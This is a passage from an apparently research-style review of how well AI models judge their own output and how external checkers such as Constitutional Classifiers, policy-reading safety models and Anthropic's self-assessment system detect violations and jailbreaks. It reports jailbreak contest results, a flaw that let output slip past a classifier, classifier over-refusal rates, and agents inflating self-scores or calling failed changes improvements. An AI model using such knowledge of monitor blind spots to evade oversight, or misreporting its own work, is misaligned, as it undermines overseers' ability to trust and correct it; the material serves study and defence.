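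GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human ones under a third prompt, which showed it one essay at a time and none of the dialogue. This suggests that the model had not misread the rubric from the start, since these scores would then have been too high as well. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores appeared when author and judge saw the same earlier rounds, and became insignificant when one saw more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to the same misinterpretation, in which case the loop would be partly responsible for it. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and people rated its later drafts higher.

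Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models over ten rounds of translation, writing and mathematics. They defined self-bias as a model's average score for its own output minus the true score. A graduate student marked 50 translations by each of three models before and after the ten rounds, deducting up to 25 points for errors. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, but the translations did not measurably improve.

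In one example, GPT-4 wrote that rats without diabetes had developed it, reversing the meaning of a sentence about diabetic mice that had recovered. Two revisions mainly changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated". GPT-4 raised the score it gave its own text from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 before and after.

Part of this rise would occur even with an unbiased judge, because Xu and colleagues' loop accepted a revision only when the model scored it higher. Suppose every draft deserves a 6, and the model gives it a 5 or a 7 with equal probability. After ten rounds of revision, the chance that no draft has scored a 7 is one in 2,048, so the kept draft's average score rises from 6 to almost exactly 7. A loop that keeps its highest-scoring draft should therefore score that draft again before reporting the result.

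Newer systems show the same gap on some tasks. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly changed a product while a program outside the agent's reach simulated users to measure the real effect. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 percent of the changes brought no gain or did harm. A loop that relied on the agent's verdict accepted every change and ended 19 percent below its best state. Even with a stronger judge that read the whole product, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, 44 percent of the accepted cycles had made things worse. The judge gave no false approvals on a task where the text itself showed whether it met the goal.

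Park and Choi's pilot was small, but its contrast matters for written principles. A model can't tell from an answer alone whether readers will find it clear, so its clarity score is a guess no matter how many times it repeats the check.

Rising scores sometimes reflect real improvement. In *MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, the reviewing model's scores rose with each round, and the developers suspected that it scored later drafts higher just because they came later. But a model judge still preferred the later drafts when the developers hid their order, and a brief human inspection also found them better. The first reports had obvious faults to fix, such as figures that were hard to read, whereas in Stroganov's experiment GPT-4o kept adopting new prompts even though it couldn't tell their effects apart.

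### Small effects and harsh self-judges

Some models show little leniency on these tests. Tsui found a small or even negative blind spot in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the wrong claim in every trial that Chen and colleagues ran, including those where the claim appeared only in the model's own thoughts, and GPT-4.1 did so 82 percent of the time. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee low leniency, since Qwen3 30B still gained 30 points from the memory label. Khullar and colleagues, who also tested GPT-5, found the bias in every model they tested, though not in every setting.

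*RefusalBench* (2025) compared how often a model passed its own text with how often other models passed the same text, and found differences in both directions. The table gives the first rate minus the second, in percentage points.

| Model | Simpler questions | Questions on several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −8.7 | −26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +1.5 | +6.6 |
| GPT-4o | +8.1 | +20.0 |
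| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +15.6 | +43.0 |

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern in assessments of business risk. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated itself lower than other models rated it, and human experts agreed with the lower rating, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 rated themselves too highly. The paper suggests that Anthropic's self-critique training may have made Claude stricter, but doesn't test this.

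These comparisons keep the text fixed and change the judge, so they can't show whether a model is strict with its own text in particular or with all text. Claude may be stricter than other models overall and still judge text in its own turn more leniently, as its 41 percent blind spot suggests.

In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 35 percent of its own correct solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B, a reviewer from another model family, rejected only 2 percent of the same solutions. Tanveer reads this as the opposite of self-preference, but Gemini never reviewed another model's solutions, so the experiment can't show whether it judges its own work differently. Also, 16 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals. The result does show that self-review can be too harsh as well as too lenient.

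### Remedies that keep the same model

The easiest remedy is to show the answer to the same model in a new conversation. This removed the leniency in Khullar and colleagues' tests of code, but it has a smaller effect on finding specific faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review the material under four conditions. Precision is the share of reported faults that were among the planted errors, and F1 combines precision and recall into a single score.

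| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished piece | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation that produced it | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The finished piece and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was significantly better than a second review in the same conversation, but not better than a single review. Song first reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. The advantage over a single review disappeared after Song excluded one run, whose recorded findings appeared almost entirely word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Because Song planted the errors, the test may understate how much a fresh review helps with errors that a model makes itself. But the best recall was 28 percent, so leniency was probably not the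 main reason the reviewer missed errors.

Relabelling the text works if it moves the text to a different place in the conversation, but adding a sentence that names another author does little. Chen and colleagues' method also requires the program to know which claim to copy, and finding that claim is the critic's job. A program can avoid this problem by presenting the whole answer as a user's message, which in effect starts a new conversation. The program shouldn't tell the model that the answer is correct, because when Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to treat the memory message as true and not verify it, the rate at which it adopted wrong claims rose from 3 to 70 percent.

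Developers can add "Wait" only if they can write into the model's own turn, which most commercial services don't allow. For loops with several rounds, Pan and colleagues' results suggest also withholding from the critic the history that the reviser sees.

There is less evidence for judging one principle at a time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes splitting an overall score into yes-or-no questions that people can audit, but gives no measurement of how this affects leniency. Pan and colleagues' judge scored four rubric items separately, but in a single response. GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores rose together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stalled after one round or fell, while the model's scores stayed high. Scoring the items separately did not prevent inflated scores, but it showed which items were affected.

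## How reliable are the external checkers?

A model that reviews its answer in a new conversation is less lenient, but it may still misread a principle the same way it did while writing. How much an external checker helps depends on what information it has and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

### What each kind of checker works from

| Checker | What it works from | Violations it cannot detect even in principle |
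|---|---|---|
| Program | The characters of the answer, or the result of running it as code | Those that no exact rule captures, such as an unkind tone |
| Trained classifier | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Those against a rule that the developer added after training |
| Another model, given the principles | The principles, the answer and anything else in the prompt | Those that depend on facts missing from both the prompt and its training |
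| Person | The same text, plus anything the person can look up | Those that appear only across thousands of answers, such as slightly shorter replies to one group of users |

A program returns the same verdict every time and takes very little compute. But Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that checks of formatting and keywords became inadequate once models began to write long answers. People are far more flexible but far slower. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 pairs of an answer and a requirement, or roughly 12 minutes per pair, including the time spent on a second set of labels and settling disagreements.

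A traditional classifier never receives the written rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the developer later permits something the rule used to forbid, the classifier will keep flagging it until someone retrains it.

Any checker is also limited by its input. "Yes, that dose is fine" may be sound advice for an adult and dangerous for a toddler, and a checker that receives only the answer can't tell whether the patient is an adult or a toddler. Giving the checker the question too solves this case, but it doesn't help when the deciding fact lies outside the conversation, such as whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one.

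### A classifier trained from a constitution

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are checkers trained using a written constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed them to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The constitution lists categories of permitted and forbidden content, so it is narrower than the constitutions in earlier sections. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

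The training has four steps.

1. A model without harmlessness training writes requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second prompt filters out accidental refusals.
2. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. They add harmless requests written by contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what to leave alone.
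4. They fine-tune two language models on the labelled examples. The input classifier judges the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold.

In a test of the first prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

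The next version had a much longer list of permitted content and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent and increased compute use by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, where harmless requests look most like forbidden ones.

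The 86 percent baseline comes from a deliberately hard set of prompts, from which Sharma and colleagues had removed any that failed even against a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the human contest, jailbreaks succeeded about 14 percent of the time without the prototype classifiers and 0.5 percent with them. The reduction is large on both sets, but neither baseline estimates how often jailbreaks work in normal use. Another language model compared each answer with a rubric to decide whether the attack had succeeded.

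The classifiers did not stop every attack. In a public demonstration in February 2025, four participants got through all eight questions on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. During the earlier contest, a flaw in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so even a correct flag did not always stop the output in time.

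### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. This used about 50 percent more computation but roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious breaches, defined as attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

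To reduce compute, the researchers added a lightweight first stage that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier that needs more compute. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't lead to a refusal. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on the internal activity that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The second stage also uses the probe, because the probe and the separate classifier each catch some things the other misses.

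| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Serious breaches that testers found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The checkers do add less compute than before, but the first row exaggerates the drop. The 1 percent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is for Claude Opus 4, which takes more compute to run than the model behind the 23.7 percent, so the same checker adds proportionally less. Cunningham and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, in which the final system uses one fortieth as much compute as their single classifier for requests and answers.

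The evidence that the successor also stops more attacks is weaker. If it were no better than the first generation, we would expect about 3.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 12 percent of the time. The 0.05 percent figure is more solid because it comes from a month of real traffic. It puts an upper limit on false alarms, but recall on real traffic is unknown because nobody labelled the conversations that the system let through.

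### A model that reads the policy at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a text and returns a classification with its reasoning. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often several models classified a text correctly under every one of several policies at once. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, GPT-5 Thinking 43.2 percent, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool for the same job, 52.2 percent. An error on any policy makes the whole result count as wrong, so accuracy on each policy must be higher. The report doesn't give the number of policies per text, but if errors were independent, 46.3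 percent would correspond to about 86 percent accuracy per policy with five policies and about 93 percent with ten.

On two public sets of moderation examples, where the task was simpler, the same model reached F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Checking content against a written policy also takes a lot of compute, up to 16 percent of the total in some of OpenAI's launches, so the company uses small classifiers to select what the slower model reviews.

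A model that receives a policy may not follow it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking texts that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3 4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard 8B, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent. It apparently relied more on a general sense of what is unsafe than on the rules it was given.

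Ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden this. With the rules in their original order, DynaGuard was the most accurate of the four models that Li and colleagues compared, at 81.7 percent. Reordering the rules lowered its accuracy to 74.2 percent. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing product. They did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, so the size of the problem in that model is unknown. A developer can run the same test on any checker by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdict changes.

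### How well model judges agree with people

All these scores depend on labels that someone has to supply. The table compares Bell and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1, with their 50 human raters. The judge and the raters used the same five-point scale, on which a 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

| Constitution | Two people agree on violations | Judge and a person agree | Average gap between two people | Average gap between judge and a person |
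|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten principles | 85% | 89% | 0.94 points | 1.03 points |
| Twelve principles | 80% | 81% | 1.09 points | 0.71 points |

The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human raters slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This can happen when raters sometimes depart from a common verdict and the judge does so less often. Suppose all raters give the common verdict at the same rate and err independently. If two raters agree 85 percent of the time, each gives the common verdict about 92 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with a single rater only that often. Under these assumptions, GPT-4.1 matched the common verdict in about 97 percent of cases for the ten principles and 90 percent for the twelve.

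The agreement Bell and colleagues report could be due to chance. When violations are rare, two raters agree most of the time by chance. If each flagged a random 10 percent of answers, they would still agree on 82 percent. The reported percentages don't correct for this, so they are weak evidence that either the people or the judge can identify the few answers that break a principle.

In Peng and colleagues' more demanding test, a judge had to decide whether a long research report, or the full log of a coding agent's work, met one written requirement. The two sets of human labels agreed on 90.4 percent of cases, or 0.81 after correction for chance. The researchers then settled the disagreements and scored 18 models against the result using balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of met requirements a judge accepts and the share of unmet ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50 percent.

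On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 percent, while the human labels averaged 94.5 percent before disagreements were resolved. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 percent and people 90.5 percent. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the final labels were based on their own. The best judges therefore match trained annotators when a requirement is clear, but the researchers had first removed about 6 percent of the requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A weak judge can be useless even on clear requirements, as with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 51.6 percent on research reports.

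The strong models typically erred by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In one example, an assistant had to keep its hidden instructions secret. It rightly refused to reveal a password-like key but explained that a strict internal rule forbade it, which disclosed the instruction. The judge considered only the refusal and passed the answer.

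Peng and colleagues also varied how many requirements a judge checked at once. On coding logs, every model tested lost accuracy, often more than ten points, when a prompt contained four or five requirements. On the much shorter research reports, the changes were small and mixed. This is relevant to Reflect, which scores a whole constitution in a single prompt, though its answers are much shorter than the logs or reports.

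### Principles with more than one reading

Real constitutions contain the kind of wording that Peng and colleagues removed. The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec often interpreted such wording differently. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent.

| Pair of judges | Same verdict |
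|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

At these flag rates, judges who decided at random would agree about 52 percent of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42.

The judges sometimes disagreed, and none was consistently the strictest. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied an outline of the other topics. The o3 judge passed it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it factually unreliable. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal as a polite objection in the user's interest, while Claude considered it a violation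 because users may transform their own material.

The requests were designed to force a choice between values, so agreement would probably be higher on everyday ones. But an ambiguous principle is a problem for every type of checker. A programmer must choose one reading before writing a rule, a classifier learns the reading of whoever labelled its examples, and a model or a person picks one while judging. If people divide evenly over what "factual" requires, a checker that applies either reading perfectly will look wrong to half of them. The remedy is to rewrite the principle. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement between judges to find the principles that need definitions or examples. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to state what is permitted as well as what is forbidden, because this limits unnecessary refusals.

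### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model adds little as a checker if it makes the same errors as the model that wrote the text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choices. Among 71 models on another, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

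Suppose a checker would also get wrong half of the questions the author gets wrong. If it picks the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, it will approve 30 percent of the author's errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, model judges that relied on their own answers overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

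More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the second leaderboard, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to 60 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues estimate that this rises to about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the first leaderboard the rise was smaller, from 40 to 45 percent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the trend, since two strong models that both answer correctly where the key is wrong are counted as sharing an error.

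The role of shared training data is harder to establish because Kim and colleagues did not compare training data directly. They found that models from the same company shared 2 to 7 points more of their errors, and those with the same base architecture about 8 points more. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, and there is no public explanation for this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats a different vendor as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring how much the models' errors overlap, and doing so again after every model update.

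More recent results also show that models' errors overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These correlations overstate the similarity because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

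In all of these studies, models answered questions rather than reviewed answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026) points out that earlier benchmarks of error detection weren't built to compare a model's review of its own output with another model's review. Peng and colleagues' data come closer to measuring review, because their judges checked whether work met written requirements. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the errors of two judges overlapped on average by only 16 percent for research reports and 21 percent for coding logs.

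Peng and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low, and it means that a second strong judge would catch many of the first one's mistakes. It is still higher than independent judges with these error rates would produce, which is about 4 and 7 percent if overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either makes. The task may explain why this result differs from those on multiple-choice questions. Many models can pick the same tempting wrong option, whereas these judges differed mainly in strictness, with GPT-5.4 stricter on coding logs and Claude Opus 4.7 stricter on research reports.

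A checker can also help when it comes from the same model family as the model it checks. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 11,500 examples of sound and faulty reasoning steps, then used it to check each step that models took in answering each question from ten supplied passages. Across five answering models, including Qwen3 8B itself, accuracy was on average 8.8 points higher than with the strongest alternative. When the answering models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7 to 75.2 percent, and Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 80.7 to 75.1.

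Both kinds of check used the same passages, so the verifier's advantage probably came from its training. The test questions were filtered to keep only those whose reasoning fits the verifier's format, which may have made them easier for it than ordinary questions.

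## Has self-review caught violations that separate checkers missed?

Anthropic reports that since June 2026, self-review has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods did not identify. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which Claude reviews each conversation right after replying to the user. Business Today reports that it runs on a large part of Claude's traffic and on every Claude model since Fable 5. No other test of self-review described so far is nearly as large, but this one mainly concerns how people use Claude, not faults in Claude's answers.

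### A short assessment after each reply

After each of Claude's replies, a program adds a short instruction, something like a request to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude responds with a short five-part assessment. Suppose a user mentions that a charity for flood victims doesn't exist, then later asks Claude to shorten 50 text messages that collect donations for it. The table shows an imaginary assessment of this conversation, with an invented priority scale.

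| Part of the assessment | Example |
|---|---|
| Does the conversation involve a potentially harmful request? | Yes |
| Kind of harm | Fraud |
| Priority for human review | 8 out of 10 |
| Did Claude refuse? | No |
| Reason, in one sentence | The user wants donation messages for a charity that does not exist. |

Potentially harmful requests include those that may violate Anthropic's Usage Policy, its rules on what people may do with Claude. The user doesn't see the assessment. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, adds that the assessment stays out of the context for later replies. Claude therefore doesn't read its earlier verdicts when it assesses the conversation again. This probably helps, since Song's reviewer had its lowest F1 score when it could see its first review.

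The procedure is a form of self-critique, but it has little else in common with a critique-and-revision loop. Only the question about refusal concerns Claude's own conduct, and the rest concern the user's. Claude also doesn't revise its reply, so even a correct flag leaves the reply unchanged. The harm rate is zero because a false flag can't spoil a sound answer, though it can waste a reviewer's time and expose a harmless conversation to investigation. Business Today notes that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations to investigate them. Each reply is assessed only once, so the program needs no stopping rule.

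Claude was also specifically trained to write these assessments. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments, then fine-tuned Claude on them. The training calculated errors only on the assessment, not on the user's messages or Claude's replies, so that Claude would learn to judge harmful conversations without learning to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for a valid format, the right verdict, category and subcategory, a correct statement about refusal, and a priority close to the stronger model's. The results therefore apply to a model trained as a critic, and an ordinary model given the same instruction might do much worse.

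### Why the review takes so little computation

As a language model reads a conversation, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The server keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every token it writes. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already holds the conversation, so the assessment adds only the short instruction and a few tokens of output.

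A different model can't use that cache, because the cached numbers depend on the internal settings of the model that computed them. It has to process the conversation again, along with any policy it applies. Suppose a coding session has 20 exchanges of 3,000 tokens each, and each assessment takes 40 tokens of instruction and 10 of output.

| Method | Extra tokens to process |
|---|---|
| Separate model that starts afresh after every reply | 630,000 |
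| Separate model that keeps its own cache | 60,000 |
| Self-assessment | 1,000 |

The separate model's totals leave out the policy text. A small checker also uses less compute per token, which narrows the gap. The assessment takes about the same number of tokens however long the conversation is, so it adds proportionally more to a chat of two short messages than to a long coding session.

Press accounts report that Claude's self-assessment adds under 2 percent to computation on real traffic, with about 10 tokens of output per check. That length probably applies to conversations that Claude doesn't flag, since a one-sentence reason would usually take more. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, compares the 2 percent figure with about 24 percent for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, evidently the first generation of Constitutional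 Classifiers. The successor by Cunningham and colleagues added about 1 percent, so self-assessment does not clearly use less computation than Anthropic's newest classifiers. Its advantage is that one check covers many kinds of misuse, while those classifiers guard against a narrow range of dangerous content.

### What the 78 percent measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A prompted classifier is a language model that sorts texts by following written instructions, without special training for the task. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier's verdicts as the reference, so the 78 percent doesn't measure how much of all misuse self-assessment caught.

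The figure therefore can't show whether self-review found anything new. Self-assessment gets credit when both methods flag a conversation, but when it alone flags one, the comparison counts that as a false positive, even if the user really was planning a fraud. A score of 100 percent would mean only that self-assessment had found everything the other classifier found.

If the stronger classifier flags a harmless conversation and Claude correctly passes it, that also counts as a miss. The 2025 stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec showed that strong judges often disagree about the same text, so some of the missing 22 percent may be the stronger classifier's mistakes. If Claude learned from a model similar to that classifier, the 78 percent partly measures how well Claude imitates that model, including any mistakes.

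The false-positive rate's effect on reviewers depends on how common misuse is, even though the rate sounds low. The table applies the published rates to a hypothetical 100,000 conversations and treats every conversation that only self-assessment flags as a false positive.

| Flagged by the stronger classifier | Also flagged by self-assessment | Flagged by self-assessment only | Share of self-assessment's flags that the classifier shares |
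|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 900 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 780 | 990 | 44% |
| 100 | 78 | 999 | 7% |

If one conversation in a thousand is harmful by the classifier's standard, more than nine in ten of the flags look like false alarms. These apparent false alarms also include any misuse that only self-assessment can find. People would have to read a sample to find out how many are real misuse, and the priority score helps them decide where to start.

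Self-assessment's recall is higher for high-priority conversations than overall, so it must be lower for the others. It would have caught 62 percent of the others if half of the classifier's flags were high-priority, and 74 percent if a fifth were. This is reasonable for a system that sends cases to people, who can't read everything.

The average may hide a more important difference. Claude refused in some of these conversations, so it had recognised the problem while answering, and these are probably easier to flag afterwards. Suppose Claude refused in 70 percent of the conversations and self-assessment caught 95 percent of those. It would then need to catch only 38 percent of the conversations in which Claude complied to reach 78 percent overall. Recall on these is a better measure of the value of self-review than the overall figure, because they are the ones in which a user got help. The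 refusal field in each assessment makes it possible to separate the two groups.

### The misuse that other methods missed

The evidence that self-review found something new comes from Anthropic's investigations since June, not from the comparison with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse, helped them improve their other classifiers and served as an additional layer of defence. The improvements support the idea that self-assessment found misuse the other classifiers had missed, since cases they already caught would have been less useful for finding their blind spots.

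Press accounts describe some of the system's findings. In August, it identified more than 100,000 violations involving child sexual abuse from a single customer, according to Prothom Alo. 凤凰网 says Anthropic submitted evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the system led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate scams in which fraudsters win a victim's trust before taking their money. It also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning in order to train other models. 凤凰网 presents these cases as successes shortly after saying the system had found violations other tools missed entirely, but this doesn't establish that every other tool missed each of them.

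If a classifier did miss a case as large as the August one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A classifier that caught only 1 percent of 100,000 violations would still have raised 1,000 flags. For the customer to go unnoticed, the classifier would have had to catch almost no requests of that kind, or Anthropic would have had to overlook its flags. Large cases are therefore good evidence of gaps in what the other checkers cover. They are much weaker evidence of how often self-assessment catches a single harmful conversation, because a checker with low recall can still detect a customer who breaks the rules thousands of times.

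The way Anthropic uses the flags may also deserve part of the credit. 凤凰网 reports that a program groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. Grouping removes many chance errors. If a harmless user has 20 conversations in a day and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more is about one in 1,000. But a harmless business with 1,000 conversations a day would collect about ten false flags, so the same threshold can't work for every account. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A crime novelist or a bank's fraud team may set off the same false alarm every day, and grouping would make that user look more suspicious.

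The same grouping could make other checkers more useful, so a fair comparison would apply it to their flags too. It would then count the violations, confirmed by people, that only self-assessment found, that only the other checkers found, and that both found. For example, if self-assessment found 800, the other checkers found 1,000, and 700 of these were the same, self-assessment would have added 100 violations and missed 300 that the others caught.

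These counts would also allow a rough estimate of the violations that both methods missed. Self-assessment found 70 percent of the violations that the other checkers found. If it found the same share of all violations, the total would be about 1,143, and both methods would have missed 43. This estimate assumes that the checkers miss violations independently. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to share errors, so the number that both missed would probably be higher.

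### Why a model might see more in its own conversation

A model reviewing its own reply has all the context it used to write it. In the fake charity example, the last request is only to shorten some messages about flood relief. A checker that sees only this request and the reply has no reason to object, but Claude also has the earlier remark that the charity doesn't exist. In a longer task, the deciding detail might be in a file or a developer's instructions. O'Shei (2026) makes a related argument about ability in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, saying that small moderation models fail on context because they can't reason deeply enough about it.

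A developer can also give a separate checker the whole conversation, though the checker must then process it again. Self-review needs less computation because it can reuse the cache, but a separate model that reads the same text could in principle reach the same verdict.

A second advantage is that the reviewer is as capable as the model it reviews. Developers usually choose a small model as a separate checker to save compute, and it may not understand a request that the larger model can carry out. Self-assessment improves whenever the main model does. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested four sizes of model at the same 1 percent false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest 96 percent. The 96 percent probably comes from a different set of conversations than Fable 5's 78 percent, so the two figures can't be compared. A developer who relied on a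 small model to assess itself would miss about five violations in six.

An outside test supports the argument from capability. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that commercial products that supervise chatbots performed poorly, and that a general frontier model simply asked to monitor users' inputs did significantly better. The test doesn't show that a model reviews its own conversations better than another model of similar ability would, because the model acted as an outside monitor.

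In the same test, models often answered questions even after flagging them as harmful. This helps explain how self-review can work, because asking a model separately about safety can bring out a judgement that didn't affect its reply.

The third possible advantage is that Claude doesn't need a fixed list of harms. In August 2025, Anthropic described its separate classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned Claude models that each look for specific kinds of violation, so a kind of misuse that none of them covers can get past them all. The self-assessment instruction covers the whole conversation, so Claude can raise a concern that no classifier was assigned to detect.

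According to press accounts in Prothom Alo and 凤凰网, Anthropic tested this by leaving some kinds of harm out of the assessment training. Prothom Alo says Claude still caught 90 percent of the fraud and cyberattack cases. 凤凰网 says recall hardly fell, and puts the figure for fraud at 80 to more than 90 percent. The result suggests that the training taught Claude a general way of assessing conversations, not just a set of categories. But fraud is a well-known offence, so Claude's earlier training would have included a great deal about it. Recognising a harm that nobody has described would be a harder test.

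Relying on general knowledge can also lead a model to flag what the rules permit. DynaGuard often kept flagging texts after Li and colleagues had deleted the rule the texts violated. Claude may likewise flag conduct that seems harmful but that the Usage Policy permits. That is acceptable when the goal is to discover new kinds of misuse and a person reviews the result, but it would be a problem if the program enforced the policy automatically.

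### Why a model might miss what misled it

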